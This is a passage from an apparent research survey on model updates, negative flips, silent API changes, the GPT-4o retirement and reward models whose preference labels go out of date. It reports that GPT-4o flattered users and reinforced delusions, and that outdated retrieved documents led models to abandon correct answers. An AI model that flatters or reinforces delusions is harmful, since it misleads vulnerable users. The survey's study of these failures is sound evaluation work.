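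Quick recovery is a problem when people have abandoned the norm, because the model still contains it and has only learned not to apply it. A different prompt or some loosely related training data might bring the norm back.

### A test with "keep" and "revise" items

None of Bhandari and colleagues' four datasets contains a pair whose label flips between the two stages, so judging by the labels, every loss they measured was accidental. In a real update, a model may lose some preferences by accident and others because newer judgments have replaced them. Telling these apart requires current judgments on the same pairs.

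To build such a test, the developer would take D1 test pairs that the old model handled correctly and show them to new judges without the old labels. The developer would mark a pair "keep" if the judges confirm the old label and "revise" if they reverse it. Close calls should stay out of the test. With nine judges per pair, the developer could require at least eight to agree, which would happen only 4% of the time if opinion were evenly split. The old labels need similar support, or an error in D1 could look like a change of norm.

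The most useful items would test where a revised norm stops applying. For example, judges may now prefer the shorter of two correct answers to a factual question but still want full detail in instructions for assembling a bookcase. A model that has learned to prefer short answers everywhere would pass the first item, marked "revise", but fail the second, marked "keep". The test should also include other norms, such as preferring a faithful summary to one with invented details, to detect damage to preferences unrelated to the revision.

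Keep pairs and revise pairs need separate scores. In a hypothetical test with 400 keep pairs and 100 revise pairs, two updates start from the same old model.

| Update | Keep pairs correct | Revise pairs correct | Agreement with old labels | Agreement with current labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 380 of 400 | 20 of 100 | 92% | 80% |
| Heavy | 340 of 400 | 80 of 100 | 72% | 84% |

The light update scores better on the usual measure of forgetting, even though it leaves most of the abandoned norm in place. The heavy update agrees more with current labels but loses 60 judgments that people still hold. A developer who sees only one of these totals can't tell which problem to fix.

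Retraining a model always flips some pairs, so the developer should also train the old model again on D1 with a different random seed and count the keep pairs that run gets wrong. Only failures beyond that number count against the update. The developer should then check D2 for pairs that contradict the norm. If D2 contains any, the model learned the change from its new labels, and the problem is how the developer collected them. Otherwise, the loss is a side effect of training on other preferences, and replaying the keep pairs is a reasonable first remedy.

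## Negative flips after model updates

A negative flip is an item that the old model got right and the new model gets wrong. Counting the keep pairs that an update breaks is a version of counting negative flips, an older test in machine learning. Negative flips can be common even when the new model is better on average, and users see them as something that used to work and no longer does.

### Flips behind a rising average

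*Positive-Congruent Training* (2020), which deals with image classifiers, defines the negative flip rate (NFR) as a share of all N test items:

$$\mathrm{NFR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big(\hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{old}} = y_i,\ \hat y_i^{\,\mathrm{new}} \neq y_i\big)$$

Here y_i is the correct label and the other two symbols are the models' predictions. Suppose an old reward model ranks 80 of 100 preference pairs correctly, and its replacement ranks 85 correctly.

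| | New model right | New model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 75 | 5 |
| Old model wrong | 10 | 10 |

Accuracy has risen from 80% to 85%, but 5% of the pairs are negative flips, which the old model ranked correctly and the new model ranks incorrectly. The negative flip rate could be anywhere from 0% to 15% with the same two accuracies, so the developer has to compare the models pair by pair to measure it. If the models' errors were independent, the rate would be 0.80 × 0.15 = 12%.

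Published rates don't all use the same denominator. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) divides by the number of items the old model got right, which would give 5/80 = 6.25% here. It dates the first use of the measure for language tasks to 2021.

Unlike most image classifiers, a language model can answer the same question differently each time. In *Beyond the Mean*, Cacioli (2026) therefore asked each model 2,000 multiple-choice questions ten times each. Accuracy rose by 2.8 points from Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, with the newer model reliably better on 15.3% of questions and reliably worse on 12.7%. From Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, accuracy rose by 1.6 points, but the newer model did worse on at least 10.3% of questions. Llama got worse in physics and Qwen in law.

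The threshold for a "reliable" change is lenient because it uses noise averaged over all the questions, including the many that a model always or never gets right. For the Llama pair, a move from five correct answers in ten to seven counts as reliable, but a question that both versions have an even chance of getting right would show a gap that large about half the time. Noise can't explain most of the changes, though, because they were much larger. The median was five answers in ten for Llama and nine in ten for Qwen.

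Sheng and Lu asked each question only once and got similar rates. On 3,000 questions from the same benchmark, 12.2% flipped negatively between the same two Qwen models and 9.2% between the same two Llama models. A single run is less accurate at identifying which questions changed. When Cacioli compared single answers with the repeated ones for Llama, the single answers missed 42% of the reliable changes, and a quarter of the changes they showed were not reliable.

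### One standard for both versions

Open-ended answers have no single correct label. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, score each version's answer against a reference answer and take the difference:

$$D(x) = S\big(\text{new answer}, y\big) - S\big(\text{old answer}, y\big)$$

Outputs can be scored by word overlap or by a judge model's rating. An item counts as a negative flip if its score falls after the update, and the average size of the losses is reported separately. Moving a dialogue summariser from Llama 1 to Llama 2 barely changed its average overlap score, from 32.1 to 32.3, and 49% of the summaries scored lower than before. The size of the losses matters a great deal because two samples from one unchanged model would give about the same percentage of negative flips.

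Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, calls a comparison of two such samples a null test. Kaplan also argues for using one fixed judge, because biases that apply equally before and after an update cancel out. They cancel if the judge scores every answer one point too high, but not if it favours long answers and the update made the answers longer.

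If the judge is replaced along with the model, the old and new models' results can't be compared reliably. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) had successive versions of several models grade search results from 0 to 3, with the prompts and human labels held fixed. Moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0% of all grades from right to wrong under a simple prompt, which is nearly half of those the older model had got right. Under a prompt with a detailed rubric, the same move flipped 11.5%, and overall accuracy rose slightly. From Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, only 2.3% flipped under the simple prompt. A grade counted as right only if it matched the human one exactly, so some of these flips are near misses. Still, a developer who labels preference pairs with an AI judge and then upgrades the judge may get different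 labels even though nobody's preferences have changed.

Negative flips are harder to measure when people's standard has changed. Scoring the old version by the old standard and the new version by the new standard would mix the change in the model with the change in the standard. Scoring both versions by both standards avoids this.

| By the old standard | By the new standard | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
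| Worse | Worse | A real regression |
| Worse | Better | The intended replacement of a norm |
| Better | Worse | The update reinforced an abandoned norm |
| Better | Better | A real improvement |

The old standard is hard to recover because people can't easily judge as they did two years ago. The developer therefore needs a frozen copy of the old judge model, or of a reward model trained on the old labels, and either one makes errors of its own.

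*RADE* (2026) proposes a cruder check that needs no standard for judging answers. It measures the share of requests on which the type of outcome changes, for example from answering to declining. It treats good and bad changes alike and misses any change in what an answer says, so it is used to pick out requests for a person to inspect.

### MUSCLE's compatibility adapter

Most early remedies were for classifiers. They combined several models, or trained the new model to imitate the old one. Echterhoff and colleagues adapted the second idea to language models that a developer fine-tunes for one task with a LoRA adapter. When the underlying model changes, the developer has to train a new adapter, and that is when the flips appear. MUSCLE adds a further stage:

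1. Train a task adapter on the new base model in the ordinary way.
2. Copy it as the starting point for a "compatibility adapter" and continue training on the same task data.
3. At each token of the training text, check whether the compatibility adapter's top guess is correct.
4. If it is, pull the adapter's probabilities towards those of the ordinary new model. If it isn't, pull them towards those of the old model.

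With m_i equal to 1 where the guess is wrong and 0 where it is right, the loss is

$$L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[ m_i\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\mathrm{old}}_i \,\|\, p_i\big) + (1-m_i)\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p^{\mathrm{new}}_i \,\|\, p_i\big) \Big]$$

where p_i is the compatibility adapter's distribution over the next token. If the text continues with "Friday" and the adapter's top guess is "Monday", the adapter learns from the old model, even if the old model would also have guessed "Monday". Echterhoff and colleagues want this, because users may have learned to work around a familiar mistake. It also worked better in practice. On one test, letting the old model teach only the tokens it predicted correctly cut flips by 20%, against 34% for the full method.

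Results varied a lot with the pair of models. HellaSwag tests sentence completion, and PIQA tests everyday physical reasoning.

| Update and test | Accuracy, ordinary update | Accuracy, MUSCLE | NFR, ordinary update | NFR, MUSCLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, HellaSwag | 72.9% | 79.5% | 10.3% | 6.1% |
| Llama 1 to 2, PIQA | 74.8% | 79.3% | 11.6% | 7.6% |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, GSM8K | 48.2% | 50.7% | 5.9% | 4.2% |
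| Phi 1.5 to 2, HellaSwag | 78.0% | 77.9% | 3.1% | 3.3% |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, GSM8K | 30.0% | 27.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The method cut negative flips by about 40% at best, and in one case flips increased. It helped most when the two versions were about equally accurate. It did harm when the old model was very weak. This makes sense because Phi 1 solved only 3.4% of the mathematics problems and so offered little useful signal.

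Part of the gain comes from better accuracy, since a model with fewer errors has fewer chances to flip. But in the first row, total errors fell by 24% and flips by 41%, so better accuracy doesn't explain the whole drop in flips. A run with the same extra training but only the new model as teacher would show how much the old model contributed, but the main ablations don't include one.

MUSCLE probably has the same weakness as learning without forgetting (LwF) when a norm reverses, because the old model becomes the teacher on tokens where the adapter hasn't yet learned the new norm. Echterhoff and colleagues mention the related risk of copying the old model's biases but didn't test for it.

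Newer methods aim to catch flips after the update. Sheng and Lu used signals such as the new model's confidence, or how far the two versions' probabilities had diverged, to pick the riskiest-looking 10% of requests and send them back to the old model. No signal worked best across tasks and updates. In the three cases they report, the divergence signals changed accuracy by −0.3, 0.0 and +1.8 points, and the last gain amounts to about three programming problems. They also chose the signals after seeing the results, and running two models costs more, so this is a proof of concept at most. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes automatic gates on the customer's side that block an update until it passes the customer's own tests.

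### ChatGPT in 2023 and its critics

Customers can only run such tests if they know that something has changed. *ChatLog* (2023) began recording ChatGPT's answers monthly and daily for this reason, but *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) made the problem famous. It compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, and many readers concluded that it was getting worse, while GPT-3.5 got much better at the same task.

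Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, objected that the study had mistaken changed behaviour for lost ability. According to TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023), they found that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. The March version nearly always answered "prime" and the June version "composite". When they tried 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. Switching from always guessing "prime" to always guessing "composite" produces a negative flip on every prime and a positive flip on every composite, without any loss of ability to identify primes.

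The objection applies more to the all-prime test than to the figures of 84% and 51%. A model that nearly always said "composite" would have scored close to zero on primes alone, so those figures must come from a test with both primes and composites. Always giving the same answer scores 50% on an even mix. The June result of 51% looks like guessing, but the March result of 84% is too high for that, so accuracy on that prompt did fall. Chen and colleagues attribute part of the fall to the June version's weaker response to instructions to reason step by step. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's (2023) conclusion that there was no evidence of lost capability and that users needed slightly different prompts to elicit it.

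The distinction does little to help someone whose software depends on the old prompt. Willison (2023), a developer, doubted that GPT-4 had got worse but thought the lack of release notes might be "the biggest story here".

### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 20-turn conversations in which a simulated user showed signs of delusion or conspiracy thinking. They tested GPT-5 under the API name "gpt-5-chat-latest" in August and October 2025, and the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour reversed between the two tests. OpenAI provides that name for evaluating whatever model ChatGPT currently runs, so a change was to be expected, but it meant that the August result no longer described the model available under that name.

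Keeping the same model name does not fully prevent changes in behavior either. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that one component of a pinned model's bias halved over seven weeks, while a related component stayed the same to three decimal places. The cause is unknown. As an indication of ordinary noise, the paper also reports that Claude models gave the same answer to identical prompts sent two to four weeks apart 97.5% to 98.8% of the time, whereas a GPT model did so only 85.6% of the time within days.

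*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks for unannounced changes to 189 services from ten providers over more than four months. Each check compared the probabilities for a single output token, at a cost of about 14 cents a year per service. The checks detected 37 changes, or 0.86 per service per year. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had the highest rate at 2.2, and OpenAI's 19 services showed none. The method can detect very small changes, but it doesn't show whether the answers got better or worse.

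### Pinned versions and retirement dates

Pinning means requesting one dated version of a model instead of a general name that the provider can redirect. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) covers nine providers. All nine had versioned names, but only five documented versions that customers could pin, and two published a list of which version each general name pointed to. DeepSeek's general name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. No provider gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they reached was the one described in its safety report.

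Pinning a model version postpones an update until the provider retires that version, and the retirement date can depend on where the customer bought access. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Chat app users have even less control. None of the providers with both an API and a chat app disclosed which dated version the app was running.

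GPT-4o's retirement is the best documented. On 6–7 August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users, then restored it for paying subscribers within days of a protest under the hashtag #Keep4o. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT for good on 13 February, which gave users 15 days' notice. Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) notes that OpenAI had announced the retirement of the original GPT-5 models three months ahead. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) also dates the end of GPT-4o's API access to February, but OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the model stayed available in the API.

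OpenAI justified retiring GPT-4o by pointing to its low use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people.

Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English posts on X to find what the August protesters said they had lost. About 13% described depending on GPT-4o for work, for example through prompts and routines built around how it behaved. One person who used it in a creative business called losing it without notice a huge blow. About 27% expressed attachment to the model as a companion. Many also objected to losing the choice itself, and the study focused particularly on posts that used the language of compulsion. The posts came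 from only 381 accounts that had chosen to protest, so the percentages are weak evidence about ChatGPT's users in general.

### When an update should break old behaviour

In the example of 80% and 85% accuracy, the update corrects ten items and breaks five. It is worthwhile if breaking an item does less than twice as much harm as correcting one does good. The two probably matter equally to a new customer. For a business that has built and tested a process around the old answers, one broken item may outweigh several improvements, and refusing the update can be rational.

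Reverting to the previous model repairs every negative flip but also gives up every gain. That was the right choice for OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, but it often won't be. In the relevance tests by Yu and colleagues, moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 changed 6.7% of the grades from correct to incorrect, and moving back would have done the same to 21.8%.

This arithmetic assumes that the old behaviour was good. GPT-4o was known for pleasing people, and when Kirgis and colleagues tested it and GPT-5 in the ChatGPT interface, GPT-4o showed about three times as much harmful behaviour, a category that included flattery and reinforcing delusions. A safety team would see GPT-5's restraint as the purpose of the update, even if a user who valued constant agreement saw it as a loss. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can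 lead its users to oppose its retirement. If so, users' protests are weak evidence that the old behaviour was worth keeping.

That argument doesn't refute the complaints about work. A provider can correct flattery without changing the format of a weekly report, or at least give people time to adapt. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a limited transition period in which organisations can keep using selected older models. But an old version keeps its faults for as long as it stays available, so a long transition suits changes of style and format better than corrections of dangerous behaviour.

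For a reward model, the same reasoning means limiting negative flips among the keep pairs but not among the revise pairs.

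## Reward models and judgments that depend on the date

To decide which old preference pairs to keep and which to revise, a developer has to know which judgments are out of date. An ordinary preference pair is little help because it doesn't record when someone made the choice.

### How dates enter a reward model

Several dates affect a reward model even though the preference pairs don't record them. The base model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training text ends. The raters judged with the knowledge and opinions of their time, compared answers from the models then available, and followed the guidelines then in force. These dates can be years apart, for example when a developer trains a 2026 base model on pairs from 2023.

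The training cutoff alone affects how well a model predicts text. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compares models pretrained on text from different years. Their prediction errors grow with the gap between the training year and the test year, and grow faster when the training text is older than the test text.

Son and colleagues add the missing date by attaching a time t to each pair, so that the reward r(x, y) becomes r(x, y, t). If the date only adds the same amount to both answers' scores, it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry difference. It must change the gap between them, as in

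$$r(x,A,t) - r(x,B,t) = a + b\,t$$

where t is 0 for old labels and 1 for new ones. In the earlier example of a norm that reverses from +2 to −3, a is 2 and b is −5. For a norm that still holds, b is 0. One reward model can therefore represent both norms correctly, which no blend of old and new weights could do. But it can learn b only from pairs of both periods. If every pair dates from 2023, or if the new pairs never touch a norm, the labels leave b undetermined.

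### Four ways a judgment can expire

| What changed | Example | What a reward model trained on older labels would favour | Would a date in the prompt help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact | The world's most populous country | "China" instead of "India" | Yes, if the model knows of the change and when it happened |
| Official advice | Routine beta-blockers after a heart attack that left the heart pumping normally | Prescribing them | Only a little, unless the prompt also gives the date on which the old advice lapsed |
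| A social norm | Slavery | A defence of it, if the labels come from a society that accepted it | Only if the model has learned both periods' norms |
| The standard of quality | An answer that people accepted in 2023 and reject in 2024 | The same answer of the two as before, but with too lenient a pass mark | Not needed for ranking; a pass mark needs fresh labels |

In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) looked up current answers online to the time-sensitive questions in five popular factual tests. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers no longer matched. Some mismatches are probably lookup errors, since the procedure was right in only about 90% of the cases people checked. On one test, GPT-4o mini was marked wrong for giving the current answer on 24% of the time-sensitive questions. Preference pairs with equally old labels would teach a reward model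 to penalize current answers too.

A date can correct this only if the model knows when the fact changed, which is harder than knowing the fact. *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering* (2025) reports that models performed an average of 21.7% worse on questions drawn from Wikipedia when they also had to give correct dates.

*Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) tests the effect of the date more directly, using official advice. It collects 317 documented reversals in medicine, law, software and platform policy. For 50 of them, models saw the same old document twice with only the current date changed, so that the advice was still valid the first time and obsolete the second. The date alone made little difference. When the prompt also stated when the old advice stopped applying, Qwen 2.5 72B switched correctly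 in all 50 cases. Llama 3.1 70B switched correctly in 47 cases when a sentence gave this information and in all 50 when a table did. Smaller models improved less.

These models were choosing answers, not scoring other models' answers. An AI judge that reads instructions might use a stated date equally well, but a reward model trained only on undated pairs has had no training signal for interpreting it.

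### Chatbot Arena votes by date

The evidence on quality standards comes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for one, call a tie or say both are bad. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models whose versions never changed.

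For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes averaged 17.1% and rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Among the fourteen pairs that received many votes in both years, the share rose for all fourteen, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall. Visitors' choices between the two models hardly changed. During 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes for one answer or the other stayed within about 2 points, while the "both are bad" share rose by about 14 points.

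Harder questions don't seem to be the main cause, because the rise was still 1.30 points a month on easy English prompts. A change in who voted wasn't the only cause either, because votes from the same network address became harsher by 1.90 points a month, and newcomers' first votes were harsher the later they arrived. The data aren't enough to tell whether people raised their standards or just became better at spotting flaws.

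A general rise in standards doesn't require retraining a pairwise reward model, but it matters to a developer who discards answers below a fixed score. In the fourteen long-running pairs, the log-odds that a voter would not reject both answers fell from 1.70 to 1.19. If the developer's scores are on that scale, they should all be lowered by about half a point. Labels such as "acceptable" and "unacceptable" from different years need a similar correction before they are pooled.

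Chen and colleagues show how to estimate a shift in judgments over time. For each of 18 models, they measured the monthly change on pairs that did not include that model and subtracted it from the model's own results. This reduced the average upward trend from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. A developer could similarly estimate the shift between batches of labels by repeating some pairs unchanged in every batch.

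The stable ranking is weaker evidence about norms because it pools all topics, and a complete reversal on a few sensitive questions would barely affect it. The vote log also contains no prompts or answers, so it can't be used to train a reward model on 2023 votes and test it on 2024 votes.

*Drift Happens* (2026) describes a suitable layout for that test, a grid in which each row is a model trained on data up to a given period and each column is a test period. Meta's monthly results for its chat characters have this form, but they don't isolate changes in judgment, because the conversations and answers also changed from month to month.

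### Tests of AI judges

Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, tested how newer answers affect AI judges when the standard of correctness stays the same. They trained judges to pick the correct one of two solutions to a mathematics problem. Solutions from weaker models stood in for older answers, and solutions from stronger models stood in for newer ones. The table shows results for a judge based on Llama 3.1 8B and trained with DPO. The judge scored only if it chose correctly with the solutions in both orders, so independent random guesses would score 25%.

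| Training data | Accuracy on weaker models' solutions | Accuracy on stronger models' solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker models' solutions | 39.4% | 33.9% |
| Stronger models' solutions | 39.6% | 40.9% |
| Weaker, then stronger | 40.1% | 38.4% |

Retraining on the stronger models' solutions gained 7.0 points on those solutions and lost nothing on the others; the largest gain for any judge was 7.6 points. Continued training recovered most of the 7.0-point gain, and with a different setting it nearly matched retraining for two other judges. The training method mattered more than the data. Adding supervised fine-tuning to DPO took the Llama judge to 55.3% on the stronger models' solutions, even when it trained only on the weaker models' solutions.

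The timeline is approximate. For the Llama judge, the "older" group included Ministral 8B and the "newer" group included Qwen 2.5 7B, although both models came out in autumn 2024. Because a proof doesn't become wrong with time, the experiment covers only the kind of change that iterated RLHF deals with.

In law, the correct answer can depend on the date. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) compares an AI judge with a legal expert on 192 answers to questions about amended statutes. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.82 on amendments made after the models' knowledge cutoff and 0.70 on the law as it stood before an amendment. The judge was least reliable when the correct answer was the older law, though the paper still considers it good enough for large-scale scoring.

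Adding dates can also mislead a judge. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) took pairs of passages that people had rated equally relevant to a search and asked models which was more relevant. They then labelled the preferred passage as published in 1980 and the other as published in 2025. For the most susceptible model, this reversed about 25% of the choices on average. Any change to the text might flip some near-ties, but in a second experiment, which added invented dates to 100 passages, all seven models moved newer-looking passages up the ranking, though larger models did so less. Developers who date the answers as well as the question therefore risk teaching the judge to prefer newer answers.

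AI raters can also drift without retraining, since providers update them and some search the web. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) repeated the same political questions over 25 days. For four of the chatbot configurations, scores moved by 0.46 to 0.62 on average, less than the 0.67 to 0.88 gaps between different chatbots on the same day. Shuffling the questions probably caused much of this movement.

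### Historical values in ProgressGym

Researchers cannot collect preference labels from people who lived in earlier centuries, so Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used language models as substitutes in *ProgressGym*. They further trained Llama 3 models on 38 gigabytes of text from 1221 to 2022, with separate models for each of nine centuries. Each century's model then acted as the human rater, and another model had to adapt to these raters one after another. They used a questionnaire of 5,104 items to summarize each model's values as 19 numbers.

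The simplest task is to follow values as they change. Its score is the sum, over nine centuries, of the similarity between the two sets of numbers. Each similarity is at most 1, so the maximum score is 9. Some methods trained on the current century's labels, and others extrapolated from past changes to predict future labels.

| Method | RLHF | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Current labels, continuing from the last model | 3.58 | 7.03 |
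| Current labels, restarting each century | 4.28 | 6.91 |
| First-order extrapolation, continuing | 0.58 | 6.95 |
| First-order extrapolation, restarting | 6.24 | 6.78 |
| Second-order extrapolation, continuing | 2.55 | 6.68 |
| Second-order extrapolation, restarting | 6.75 | 6.62 |

Second-order extrapolation assumes that labels keep changing at the same rate. If a pair's label was −1 last century and is +1 now, the prediction is +3 for the next century and +5 for the one after. A label that has stayed at +1 is predicted to remain +1. The method therefore gives the most weight to judgments that have recently reversed, whereas pooling lets the old labels offset the new ones. The method needs labels for the same pairs in every period, which developers seldom have.

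The RLHF scores look too unstable to rank the methods. Under the published formula, first-order extrapolation repeats the current labels, so its scores should match the first two rows. The DPO scores nearly do, but the RLHF scores are 0.58 and 6.24, compared with 3.58 and 4.28 for the current labels. Unless the formula is a misprint, those gaps are noise. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and suggest that DPO did better because it has no reward model to add its own biases.

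The historical raters may also be poor substitutes for people. They started from a model already trained on modern text, and Qiu and colleagues found that they reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent. Nearly all the documents are in English. ProgressGym is useful for comparing update methods, but it can't show how well a reward model would follow a real change in norms.

### Comparing the remedies

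Retraining on new labels can correct all four kinds of expired judgment if the developer removes or down-weights the old labels that contradict them. It is also the only remedy that teaches a reward model about new kinds of answers. But it works only until the next change. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) gives an extreme example. Each prompt included a year, and the model was deliberately built as a mixture of three behaviours, which answered questions up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refused later ones. Successive rounds of training favoured the later cutoffs, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at 0%. Good results up to the latest year therefore don't guarantee good results in the next, although a model built to fail can't show how common such failures are.

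Retrieval, which finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, suits facts and official advice as long as the documents are current. In Ahmed and colleagues' tests, models followed up-to-date documents in 97% to 100% of trials. After seeing outdated documents, a Llama model abandoned 30% of its correct medical answers and a Qwen model abandoned 37%, even with no instruction to trust the documents. GPT-5.5 abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers after seeing an outdated document. Ranking documents partly by date reduced the damage by 4.6 to 10.0 points when the dates were accurate, but wrong dates could make it worse.

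Stating today's date in the prompt takes even less effort. Some prompts already do this. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) reproduces one that gives both a knowledge cutoff of December 2023 and a current date in July 2024. *Set the Clock* (2024) compares this approach with fine-tuning for making Llama 2 answer as of a chosen year. Fine-tuning worked better, even with no date in the prompt. The knowledge was evidently in the model, but stating the date wasn't enough to elicit it.

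Written criteria state the norm in the judge's instructions, for example "prefer the shorter of two correct answers". A developer can edit that sentence in a minute without collecting new labels or changing the other criteria. *SoFA* (2024) trains models to follow rules supplied at the time of use, and *Align on the Fly* (2023) similarly adapts a chatbot to established norms. Stating when advice lapsed had a strong effect, which also suggests that explicit rules work better than dates from which the model must infer the rule. However, criteria help only if the judge follows them, and a judge trained on old pairs may keep applying the old norm. Criteria also omit anything raters care about that nobody has written down.

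When a norm has clearly changed, editing the criterion looks like the best first step, followed by retraining once new labels exist. No one has compared these remedies on one reward model with the same set of outdated judgments, so this ranking is based on experiments with other kinds of model.

### Why a changed choice is not always a changed value

A rater who preferred "China" in 2020 and "India" in 2025 wanted a correct answer both times, and a doctor who stops recommending beta-blockers still wants the patient to live. Of the four kinds of change, only a changed social norm clearly involves different values, and even then people may have learned new facts about who is harmed.

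People can also change their choices without changing their values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, 404 people decided which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over at most two weeks. When they saw the same case again, they changed their answer 6% to 20% of the time, more often for hard cases. Random mistakes could produce rates like these. If a person with fixed values picks the wrong patient 10% of the time, two of their answers to the same case will differ 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of the time.

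The researchers found different patterns behind the changes. Some participants came to consider fewer factors, while others varied at random. Considering fewer factors could reflect a settled view or fatigue. A developer would need to respond to these two causes in opposite ways, but can't tell them apart from the choices alone.

Repeating a pair within a session shows how much raters' answers vary from noise, which gives a baseline for comparing answers across sessions. The kidney study repeated pairs both ways. If answers differ no more between sessions than within them, there is no sign of a lasting change. If they differ more and keep moving in one direction, the developer can ask raters for their reasons and show them facts they may have missed. Even a lasting change does not settle which preference a model should follow, particularly if the raters formed the later one while talking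 to the model.

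## What developers disclose about collecting new feedback

A developer has to ask people again to find out whether a norm has changed. Some developers have described how they did this for models released up to 2024 and for a few consumer products since. They disclose much less about the leading models of 2026.

### Early accounts, 2022 to 2024

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early version of iterated RLHF at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the better of two answers at each turn. In the last phase, the team updated the models behind the chat roughly once a week for about five weeks and gathered 22,000 new comparisons. Each time, they mixed the new comparisons with the existing ones and trained a new reward model and policy.

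The model was meant to learn both helpfulness and harmlessness, but all 22,000 new comparisons in this refresh concerned helpfulness. The 44,000 comparisons on harmlessness came from earlier phases, so if people's views of what counts as harmful had changed during those weeks, the reward model would not have learned the change.

Bai and colleagues also tested whether newer data helps when the amount of data stays the same, which the four-round simulation did not test. They trained one policy with about 44,000 comparisons from the first phase and another with the same number drawn equally from all three phases. Crowdworkers preferred the second policy, so the newer data helped. Part of the gain may come from the raters, because the pool of crowdworkers changed during the project and Bai and colleagues think the quality of the crowdworkers' work probably improved.

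The final reward model matched 74% of the labels from the first phase, 70% from the second and 67% from the newest. Bai and colleagues say accuracy fell because better answers are harder to tell apart. Lower accuracy on a new batch is therefore weak evidence that a norm has changed.

For *Llama 2*, Meta collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions of the chat model. It set aside 1,000 comparisons from every batch for testing, which makes it possible to measure forgetting batch by batch. It also kept the public datasets it had started with, because they did no visible harm and might make the reward model harder to exploit.

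According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta post-trained Llama 3 in six rounds. In each round, it trained the reward model on all the preference data available by then, but used mainly the latest batches for DPO. If a norm had reversed between rounds, DPO would have trained the model to follow the new norm, while the reward model might still have given higher scores to answers that followed the old one. The two stages could then have worked against each other, because Meta used the reward model to pick the best of 10 to 30 sampled answers for supervised fine-tuning.

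Meta also discarded pairs in which annotators rated one answer only slightly or marginally better. This removes many noisy labels, but it may also remove the first signs of a changing norm, when people are still unsure which answer they prefer.

### Products that learn from live use

The code editor Cursor updates its models far more often. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains this model on whether people accept its suggestions. In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion scores 0.75, a rejected one scores −0.25 and showing nothing scores 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted then scores p − 0.25 on average, so the model maximizes its average reward by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance.

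Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a checkpoint and collect the data for the next training step. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. The number of accepted suggestions rose by about 1% (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), so the main benefit was fewer unwanted suggestions.

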